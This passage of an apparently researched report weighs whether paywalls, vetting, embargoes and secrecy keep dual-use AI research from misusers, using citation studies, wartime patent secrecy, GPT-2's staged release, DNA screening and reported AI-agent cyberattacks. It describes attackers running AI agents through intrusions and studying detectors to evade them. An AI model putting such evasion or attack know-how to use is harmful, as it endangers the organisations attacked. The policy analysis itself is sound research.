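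The balance changes if a paper becomes easier to use. If the share of the public able to use it rose from 2% to 20%, the same barrier would stop 180 such people instead of 18, with no change in who had access.

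## Are insiders the readers whom restrictions on AI research are meant to stop?

In astronomy, nearly everyone who could use a paper could already read it. The same reasoning applies to a dual-use AI paper only if the people able to misuse it can already read it. A government weapons programme can subscribe to any journal it wants, but a fraudster who can run a paper's code on a laptop may have no library account.

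A research team would not necessarily trust an insider. The weapons programme would get past a paywall, but if it applied honestly for vetted access, a review committee would turn it down.

### Seven kinds of reader

The table compares the main types of reader a team might want to stop or reach. Its entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Reader | Would a paywall stop them? | Would vetting stop them? | Could they use the result? | Would they cite it? |
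|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI laboratory | No | Often, if it wants the material for a product | Yes | Sometimes |
| Academic researcher | Rarely | Only if they do not apply or the committee refuses them | Usually, though some lack computing power | Usually |
| State programme | No | Yes, unless it deceives the committee or steals a copy | Usually | Almost never |
| Skilled criminal | Sometimes, but pirated copies are an option | Yes, with the same exceptions | Often for software, rarely for laboratory work | No |
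| Novice | Often | Yes | Rarely without help | No |
| Defender, such as a security team | Rarely at a large company, often at a small one | Only if the committee refuses or is slow | Varies | Sometimes |
| AI agent working for a user | If it would stop the user, and sometimes even if not | If it would stop the user | Increasingly for software, but it still needs materials for laboratory work | Only if the user publishes |

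Of the readers in the table, only academic researchers usually cite what they use, so a citation count would miss nearly all deliberate misuse, whether or not the misusers had a subscription.

### Where misuse needs rare resources

The comparison with astronomy works best when misuse is expensive. Some results are useful only to people with a large computing cluster, a well-equipped laboratory or a team of specialists. Anyone who can pay for those can also pay for journals, so a paywall on such a result is probably futile.

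Removing details from papers would not help much more. A state programme with good engineers can write the missing code from a description of the method, as skilled readers have done for many published AI papers. It may also be able to make the discovery on its own.

These arguments are weaker for vetting, because even the best-funded reader lacks the material until a committee approves an application. In the earlier formula for lost access, the share of readers who lose access is close to zero for a paywall in a rich field, but it can be large for vetting.

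Suppose 1,000 well-funded researchers would use a dataset if it were freely available. A paywall shuts out 20 of them, but 10 of those get a copy from a colleague, leaving 10 without it. Under vetting, 300 apply and the committee approves 280. The other 720 go without, unless someone breaks a non-disclosure agreement. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't estimate how many insiders vetting would stop from citations staying flat after a paywall goes up. Vetting also has a drawback, since nearly all of the 720 would have done nothing harmful with the dataset.

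### Able to use a result but not to discover it

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Some attackers fall outside this zone and gain nothing from a paper, either because they could have worked out the result alone or because they cannot follow it.

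Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a result. Sixty could discover it themselves, and 80, including those 60, could use it after reading a published description. Publishing the description therefore helps 20 groups. If the researchers also release working code that 95 groups could run, publication helps 35. If the idea is so original that only 5 groups could have discovered it, the description alone helps 75.

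The example shows why a team might restrict different parts of its work for different reasons. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters most to less skilled groups, since skilled groups can write their own. The trained model matters most to groups that cannot afford the computing power to train one. A team worried about a state programme would therefore gain little by withholding the code but publishing the method, which is what the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues were most willing to do.

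Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a restriction by the most capable attackers. A state may employ researchers who can manage without the paper, but many other people have less talent and computing power. Rebuilding a model from a paper is also easier than coming up with the original idea, so even a competent state team may gain from publication.

Their reply to the objection that somebody else will soon publish the same result is more debatable. They think researchers should ignore this objection and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If every team publishes because it expects the others to, nobody holds anything back, even when everyone would be safer if they did. This is a good argument for a conference or a funder, which can set rules for many teams. It is less persuasive for a single laboratory that knows a rival will post the same result next month,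 because holding back would delay publication by only a few weeks.

### Is the text what novices lack?

People who doubt that restricting papers does much good often argue that text is rarely the main obstacle, because a novice with the instructions still lacks the skill to carry them out. The best evidence on this comes from a trial with a different purpose. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus.

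They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks, with goals but no written protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

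The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were signs of a modest benefit on other measures. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to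 get further through the steps of each task.

The trial does not show what would happen if someone restricted a paper, because Hong and colleagues varied the help people had, not which papers they could read. Both groups could search the web, and the internet group's permitted sources included preprint servers and online textbooks.

The trial does show that freely available text is often not enough for difficult laboratory work. The internet group had the open web, a laboratory and up to 156 hours, but 71 of its 76 members failed to complete the core tasks. Lack of skill was a serious obstacle to such work, even though the researchers had supplied the equipment and materials that people outside a trial would have to find themselves.

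Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half the internet group managed it using what they found online. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. When a task is simple enough to learn from a video or a written guide, removing the guide could stop people who would otherwise succeed.

A restriction can also be worth having when access to the text is not the main obstacle. If only 5 novices in 100 could follow a published method, restricting it stops at most 5 of them. That may be too few to justify the restriction if the worst they could do is send spam, but it could easily be enough if one of them might start an epidemic.

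### Attackers with ordinary tools

Computer attacks do not need a laboratory, and by late 2026 official agencies were reporting that AI had a much larger effect on them. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that runs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. The NCSC found that this software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without it, and that it cost little to run at scale.

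The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, described largely automated campaigns around the world since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

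None of the weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers exploit was new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. AI had made ordinary attacks quicker and cheaper. The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Defenders had originally designed such software to test their own systems.

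This is a direct case of dual use, but restricting access to a paper's text would not have removed the software or the models. To prevent this misuse, the developers would have had to control who could run the programs. The reports therefore support restricting code and trained models more than they support restricting papers.

The agencies' accounts are also weaker evidence than a trial. The agencies could not compare the same attackers with and without AI, and the published accounts do not say how skilled the attackers were. According to the NCSC, the attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, so some of the reported rise could be due to attacks being easier to notice. As recently as 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in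 newly discovered software flaws.

The difference from Hong and colleagues' results is not surprising, because their participants used models from mid-2025 and had to handle living cells, while attackers in late 2026 had newer models and needed only a computer. An AI agent can carry out every step of some computer attacks, but a novice in a laboratory still has to do the physical work.

### Do AI agents make papers matter more?

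Kurtz and colleagues predicted in 2005 that free access to papers would have a much larger effect on citations once entering a field required little more than time and ability. They mentioned "a substantial effort" already under way in astronomy to open its data, but they are unlikely to have expected that people would also be able to pay for some of the ability.

An AI agent can write a missing program, correct its errors and explain a method to someone who has never studied the field. For results that run entirely on a computer, this makes it easier for outsiders to enter the field, as the prediction requires. If an outsider's agent can turn a paper's description of a method into working code, the description becomes more useful to the outsider, and removing the code from the paper does less to stop them.

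Barriers to entry have fallen less for results that need a laboratory or a huge computing cluster. Agents can help with planning, but someone still has to buy the equipment and do the physical work. The prediction for dual-use AI research therefore depends on what a paper is about. Price and other limits on access to the text should matter more than they used to for a paper on automated fraud, but only a little more for one on making a toxin.

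A direct test would compare how much free access affects use in the same field before and after agents became common. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 instead concerns the earlier step of whether AI tools can get the papers.

Some AI research agents cannot read paywalled papers. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that relies entirely on open-access literature, and presents this as a limitation that other scientific agents share. In biomedical research and computational biology, about 50% to 55% of papers are open access, so an agent like this could miss around half of the relevant work. In pharmacy and chemical engineering, less than 10% are open access, so it would miss nearly all the relevant work.

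Language models also mostly cite open-access papers when they answer from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked whether the papers existed. The models invented 11% to 57% of the references. Of the real papers, 77% to 92% were open access, depending on the model.

Some of that high share would occur even if price made no difference, because one of the four fields was natural-language processing and AI, where most papers are free. If every paper in that field were free, 55% were free in each of the others, and the models cited all four equally, the overall share would be about 66%. That still leaves a gap of at least 11 percentage points. The models also tended to name famous papers, with median citation counts of 359 to 1,133. Famous papers may be more likely to be free for other reasons, which is quality bias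 again.

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, avoided the problem by changing only the access. They had a list of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They asked two AI agents to find as many as possible, first without a library account and then with a University of Manchester login.

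| Agent | Articles found without a login | Articles found with a login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 42 | 82 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 15 | 79 |

Without the login, Codex found 49% fewer articles and Claude Code 81% fewer. Paywalls have never been shown to reduce researchers' citations by nearly as much. But Al Kalbani and colleagues studied only one topic and ran each agent once under each condition. The task was also unusually demanding, because the agents had to show that the exact phrase appeared in each article, and many articles mentioned it only in passing. An agent that needed only the main papers on a subject could often find them from their abstracts.

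Besides price, blocks on automated requests were an obstacle. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals become free after a year, but without the login Claude Code found none of the 11 on the list, because the society's website blocked its requests. Codex, which the site did not block, found 8. A publisher can thus keep an article free for people while blocking some of the agents that might read it for them. A person can easily get round the block by downloading the article and giving it to the agent.

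An AI agent's access to papers depends mostly on its user's, so an agent working for a university researcher is an insider, while one working for someone without a library account is an outsider. Most AI papers are free, so even an outsider's agent can read most of them today. If a team put a dangerous paper behind a paywall, an outsider would lose both the paper and an agent's help with it, while a researcher with a subscription would lose neither.

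Agents may also make it harder to rely on obscurity. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that readers who came to arXiv through Microsoft's Bing, after it added an AI chatbot, opened more varied and less-cited documents than readers who came through Google. Authors who had adopted language models also cited works that were about four and a half months younger on average and had slightly less impact. This seems to conflict with Naser's finding that models name famous papers, but Naser's models relied on memory while Bing's searched the web. Everything on arXiv is free, so the result concerns how people find papers, not whether they can pay for them. Ten years ago, most outsiders may not have found a hazardous method in a little-read paper, but a search agent could now find it in minutes.

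### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Many of the readers who can use a result are trying to prevent the harm, but in the comparison so far, all of them count as possible threats. In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe weigh what attackers gain from publication against what defenders gain.

They ask two main questions about attackers. The first is whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing about it from each other. The second is whether attackers could absorb and apply what the paper contains, which depends on whether they read research, how much they need beyond the paper, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for their own purposes, for example by studying a detection system to evade it.

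The same questions apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning about something they already know. Three further questions decide whether knowledge leads to protection:

- How many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Computer-security researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. AI researchers have often borrowed this practice, and the arguments for it, when deciding what to release. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is risky because the effects of publishing can be very different in the two fields. They give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone.

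| Question | Flaw in a program | AI that imitates voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some could rebuild a published system, but few could have had the original idea |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Partly, since a detector might have to monitor calls and would raise false alarms |
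| Can defenders spread it easily? | Often through an automatic update | No, because people everywhere rely on voices to recognise each other |

A software patch removes a flaw without changing how anyone lives, but warning people that any voice might be fake makes them doubt real callers too. Detecting fakes may also become an arms race. The researchers who built Grover, a system that generates false news articles, found that articles that had already passed their detector were harder for it to catch unless they trained it on many new examples.

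Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They did not measure how often, and they based their conclusion on examples of fraud and disinformation that were prominent in 2020. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not by itself show that a team should withhold anything.

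Much of the harm the agencies described in the attacks of 2026 comes from AI breaking into ordinary computer systems, for which patches exist. The NCSC says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That makes disclosure look better than it does for voice cloning. But the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed, so finding a solution is not enough even in computer security, and a slow fix protects fewer people when attackers move faster.

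The agency's blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* also acknowledges that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker can let an agent try thousands of things and ignore the failures, but a hospital that did this on its own network could shut down something it needs. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature. If he is right, the same paper may now help attackers sooner than it helps defenders, which is an argument for giving defenders a head start.

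### Secrecy can shut out defenders first

The most serious objection to restricting access is that it may stop the wrong people. A small company defending its own network is in much the same position as the small firms in the patent studies. If such companies also avoid pirated copies while criminals use them, a paywall could keep out more defenders than attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and are likely to discover the same things themselves. For example, a social network that wants to detect machine-written posts does not need to wait for a paper. This answer is reasonable for threats that a few companies can deal with centrally, but it does not cover a bank's customers or a town council, who have to protect themselves.

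Restriction also excludes people who might find mistakes. Cryptographers publish their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that many flaws in AI systems may go unnoticed without similar openness. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued for releasing his team's text generator, saying that researchers need such tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them. Independent reviewers also need to see the method to tell whether a laboratory has exaggerated the danger.

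Laboratories have reasons to exaggerate the risk of misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could use it as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and that less openness could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy research groups and countries. They think proper institutions for deciding what to withhold would reduce both risks. The Montreal institute suggests a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, so that outsiders could check for bias. But attackers who read the list would also learn that a hazardous result exists and roughly why it is dangerous. A confidential list open to independent auditors would avoid that, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

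The institute also considers the risk that stricter rules could drive dangerous work into a "black market" where nobody criticises it. It thinks this unlikely, because most AI researchers work for universities or companies and gain little from work they cannot publish under their own names. This argument is convincing for researchers who want a career. It does not apply to criminals or state programmes, but they were not submitting their work to journals anyway.

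Vetted access can avoid some of these problems by admitting defenders and reviewers while refusing likely misusers. How well this works depends on who judges the applications. They may recognise a professor at a famous university more readily than a security researcher who works alone or at an unfamiliar institution abroad. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) reports that racial and institutional biases affect who can obtain paywalled articles and scientific data. A committee that looks at names and affiliations could easily repeat these biases, turning away honest outsiders while approving a well-placed insider who intends misuse.

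## Has holding back results kept others from using them?

Secrecy restricts access much more than the barriers in the citation studies do. A subscription barrier hardly affects a professor with a good library, but secrecy excludes the professor too, and colleagues cannot share a result they have never seen. In the earlier formula for lost access, the share of readers who lose access is therefore close to 100%. Others can use the result mainly by discovering or rebuilding it independently, so uptake depends on how quickly they can do that rather than on whether they can pay for access.

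Governments and laboratories have held results back in several ways, and each blocked a different step between a result and its use.

| Case | Step blocked | Who still had access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent applications, 1940–45 | Learning that the invention existed | The inventors, government reviewers and people they had permission to tell | Until late 1945 for most |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Having the means, mainly the larger trained models | OpenAI and four partner organisations | Nine months for the largest model |
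| DNA-screening paper in *Science*, 2025 | Learning of the result, then having the data and code | The team and its partners, then approved applicants | About two years for the paper, and no fixed end for the sensitive material |
| Some Google DeepMind papers | Learning that the result existed | Google DeepMind | Six months |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Obtaining the method | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, which they told of the weaknesses | Still withheld in December 2026 |

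### Inventions kept secret in wartime

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal. From 1941, an inventor who broke an order could be jailed for two years and fined $10,000. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled some of them early and nearly all the rest on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

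In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, excluding those from the atomic bomb project, and found that 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979.

Officials had picked out the important inventions to keep secret, so the secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have been misleading. This quality bias is the reverse of the one in astronomy, where researchers seem to have posted their better papers.

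Gross therefore compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. Since most secrecy orders ended at the same time, an invention from 1940 stayed secret much longer than one from 1945.

| Year of application | Extra time before a secret application became a patent |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years |
| 1941 | 2.3 years |
| 1942 | 1.3 years |
| 1943 | 0.8 years |
| 1944 | 0.4 years (not significant) |
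| 1945 | 0.2 years (not significant) |

For each year, Gross measured the gap in later citations between secret and open patents of the same type. If officials chose equally important inventions to keep secret throughout the war, their choices affected every year's gap equally, and any change in the gap came from the length of secrecy. Gross found little sign that their standards had changed, although the share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. If this rise means they became less selective, the comparison would understate the harm from longer secrecy.

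Gross found no effect of longer secrecy on later use across all the patents, but he did find a reduction among those whose owners had no contract with the wartime research agency. In that group, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for about two years less than those from 1940, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited, after allowing for the trend in open patents. He also estimated that they received about 1.65 times as many citations. On that estimate, the extra secrecy reduced an invention's citations by 39% (1 − 1/1.65), whereas a subscription barrier might reduce a paper's by about 7%.

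The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. Patent examiners added most patent citations in this period, to show which earlier inventions a new one resembled. If a patent was not cited, that suggests nobody later made a similar invention, but an author may simply have left out a citation to a paper.

Two findings support the view that lack of information caused the loss. Firms know what they have invented, and secrecy did not reduce their citations to their own patents. Secrecy also had no detectable effect on the patents of the research agency's contractors, who could ask to share a secret invention with trustworthy people who needed it. This was an early form of vetted access, but having a government customer may also have kept contractors working on the technology.

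The loss was mostly temporary. Inventors who applied for patents three or four years later were less likely to build on the inventions that had been hidden longest, but the difference then faded. Gross also could not detect an effect on whether an invention became highly cited. Secrecy mainly affected whether an invention received one or two citations or none.

### Did the secrets get out?

To find out whether the orders had kept the inventions from the public, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He then tracked how often these stems appeared in the full text of other patents and in the books that Google has scanned.

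Before 1945, words from the secret patents showed no rise in use compared with the other new words. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump in the books. Gross concluded that the orders had worked.

The patent secrecy orders probably did keep the inventions out of print, but the enemy could have learned about them in other ways. If a foreign engineer had worked from a stolen drawing, that use would not have appeared in American books, just as a fraudster's use of a paper's code does not appear in its citations. Military secrecy rules also covered much of the same technology, so the patent orders may not be the only reason the inventions stayed out of print.

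The secrecy orders reduced later patenting by the firms that received them. Gross estimates that making all of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, rather than none, lowered its chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 by 27 percentage points. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the drop was 67 points. Part of the effect lasted until 1960, long after most of the inventions were public.

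Products were delayed too. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The effect of secrecy on American invention as a whole is harder to determine. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war, and Gross had no similar fields without secrecy to compare them with. The government could also silence every American inventor who applied for a patent on the same idea, which no AI laboratory can do.

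### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it could not stop others from publishing. It published the paper in February with the smallest version of the model, then released the larger versions over the next nine months. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

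| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI also withheld the code and training data at first, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Anyone could read about the method, so the restriction affected only the means to use it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said the gaps between releases gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each larger model.

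Other groups could build the model themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size version. Researchers at Brown University released one between then and November. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done the work.

The students started from the code for Grover, the fake-news generator. Like OpenAI, they collected their own training data from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted for. OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its data, so the students wrote their own rules. They estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, and they made it free to download.

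Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy of holding back GPT-2 depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that a great many people could replicate it. They also thought a public model would help people detect machine-written text. If they were right, holding back the model gained OpenAI little.

But the students had more help than most outsiders would. They worked at a university with two more senior co-authors, and Google provided the computing. A spammer who had to find $50,000 and learn to train a language model would have had a much harder time. The students showed that withholding a model does not stop capable insiders, but it probably did keep the model from outsiders until the students gave them a copy.

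This kind of restriction lasts only while everyone who could break it chooses not to. If six groups have each built the model, and each has an 85% chance of keeping it private, the chance that all six do so is 38% (0.85⁶). Each new group lowers that chance, even if nearly all of them are careful.

### What the nine months achieved

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show that the delay prevented misuse, because three smaller versions were already public and people do not seem to have misused those much either. The last stage also withheld very little, since the full model's text scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than text from the version public since August. OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model.

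OpenAI shared the full model with four research organisations before its release, so some people who wanted to study the dangers did not have to wait. One of them, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.

The delay did not produce a good defence. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a website with a million posts, of which 10,000 were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine-written ones but also flag 49,500 posts by real people. About 84% of the posts it flagged would be by real people. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would be 9%.

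OpenAI could have waited longer for a better detector, but replicating GPT-2 was getting cheaper. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that he could train a model as good as GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) puts OpenAI's cost in 2019 at $43,000. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, halving roughly every nine months. Almost any spammer could now afford to train such a model, which few could have done when OpenAI first withheld GPT-2.

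We cannot tell what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019, because nobody released a similar model that way at the time. The developers of Grover also held back their largest versions at first, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator.

### What developers did next

Reactions to the staged release were mixed. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which helped develop Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intentions but doubted that they warranted so much fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that AI researchers would need examples to learn from if they were going to handle more dangerous systems, and that somebody had to create those examples.

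Restricting access worked less well in a later case. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked 12 days after the service opened. When people use a model through a hosted service, without having a copy, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off users, but it can't do either with people who run a leaked copy.

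Leading laboratories now put more effort into preventing leaks. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026, they said they had used unreleased models and had tightened security around their most capable ones. Withholding the model matters more than it did in 2019, because a model that can find cryptographic weaknesses could find others that nobody has published.

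### A delay that produced a defence

Eric Horvitz's team had more success with the delay before its 2025 paper on DNA screening. They brought an early version to a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

The team spent the next ten months working in confidence with DNA-synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on better screening. Microsoft says they borrowed the approach from computer security. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, after companies around the world had adopted the improvements. In the team's tests, the improved systems caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences.

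This delay worked better than OpenAI's, partly because the problem was easier to fix. A limited number of companies sell synthetic DNA, and each could update its own software, whereas nobody could prepare every website and reader that might encounter machine-written text. In the attacker and defender framework, a good solution existed and the defenders could spread it.

The weakness also seems to have stayed secret for two years, which helped. Someone else could have found it in that time, since other scientists had the same AI tools as the team, but no one has said they did.

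The team still did not release everything once the improvements were in place. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the sensitive data and code. It vets applicants and aims to give access only to legitimate scientists doing relevant research. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme's rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

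In its account, Microsoft does not say how many people have applied, how many the committee has approved or how long the process takes. Without these figures, we cannot tell whether the scheme mainly excludes people who would do harm or people put off by the paperwork. In their framework, Carter and Butchello recommend transparent and consistent criteria for deciding who counts as a legitimate user. Publishing the number of refusals, with the reasons, would let outsiders check whether a committee applies such criteria fairly.

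Even those figures would not show how much misuse the scheme prevents. Nobody released a similar set of data openly for comparison, and the team had already dealt with much of the danger by improving the screening. A low rate of misuse could be due to the vetting, the better screening or a lack of people both willing and able to cause harm. Researchers could at least measure how much the scheme reduces legitimate use by putting a random half of some harmless datasets behind the same application process and counting how many scientists used each half.

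### Papers delayed to keep a commercial lead

Google DeepMind's six-month embargoes on some papers, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025, had a commercial purpose. Unlike a paywall, an embargo keeps a paper from rival laboratories as well as the public.

An embargo probably delays researchers' use of a paper by about as long as the embargo lasts. The early-access effect in astronomy suggests this, since astronomers began citing papers about five or six months sooner when they could read them that much earlier. Delaying AI papers by six months should therefore delay their use by roughly six months. That could be a valuable lead in a field as fast-moving as AI, where the cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen by an average of more than a third every six months since 2019.

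Delaying publication for commercial reasons does less for safety than delaying it to give defenders time. Horvitz's team used its two-year delay to warn the companies that could fix the problem. A laboratory protecting its lead has little reason to warn anyone, so defenders may learn of a danger no earlier than attackers do.

The effect of the embargoes would be difficult to measure directly, because Google DeepMind would presumably delay the papers its rivals most wanted to read. Those papers would have drawn more citations than its other work anyway. A comparison might therefore show that delayed papers were cited more than the rest, much as Gross found that secret patents were.

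By late 2026 the leading laboratories did not have one rule for all their results. Besides the attacks it described openly in July, Anthropic has published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption. In December, however, it withheld its methods for attacking cryptography that people rely on now. Even within the same field, the choice seems to depend on whether a result puts working systems at risk.

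### Two laboratories find the same result

Secrecy is hardest to maintain when several equally capable groups are working on the same problems. In October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science.

The conjecture concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a number of variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the possibilities takes 2ⁿ attempts for n variables, so each extra variable doubles the work. The conjecture was that cleverer methods could reduce this work, but that it would still grow exponentially in the hardest cases. Both companies found methods for which the work grows more slowly than exponentially.

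In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found the main algorithm on 16 October, without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. If Anthropic had kept its algorithm secret, its lead would have lasted ten days at most, and OpenAI may even have found its own first.

Anthropic made its discovery before OpenAI published, so the publication cannot have prompted it. But the two efforts may not have been entirely independent. The companies train their models in similar ways, hire from the same group of researchers and test their models on the same famous problems. These similarities make simultaneous discovery more likely, so keeping a result secret is less likely to stop others from finding it.

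One coincidence cannot show how long secrets usually last. We notice when two laboratories publish the same result, but we never hear about a result that only one laboratory has found and kept secret. A famous conjecture also attracts far more effort than an obscure weakness in a particular system.

### How long can a secret last among equals?

A simple calculation shows how much the number of rivals matters. If there are n rivals and each would take m months on average to find the result, then

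chance that no rival has found it after t months = e^(−nt/m)

The formula assumes that the rivals work independently and are equally likely to succeed in any month. The table uses m = 12 and also shows what the delay is worth if defenders replace vulnerable systems at a steady rate and finish in a year.

| Number of rivals | Chance that none has found it after 3 months | After 12 months | Average share of systems replaced when the first rival finds it |
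|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% | 43% |
| 4 | 37% | 2% | 25% |

With four rivals, a secret is very unlikely to last a year. But on average, defenders would have replaced a quarter of their systems by the time the first rival found it. If the discoverer had published at once, defenders would have replaced none before rivals knew. A secret can be worth keeping even when it is certain to come out, if defenders use the time to replace their systems.

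These figures are too optimistic if AI models are improving quickly, since each rival becomes more likely to succeed every month, and too pessimistic if some rivals also withhold their results. A second group ended the restriction on GPT-2 by releasing its own copy, but two careful laboratories can make the same discovery and both keep it secret.

### Buying time to replace weak cryptography

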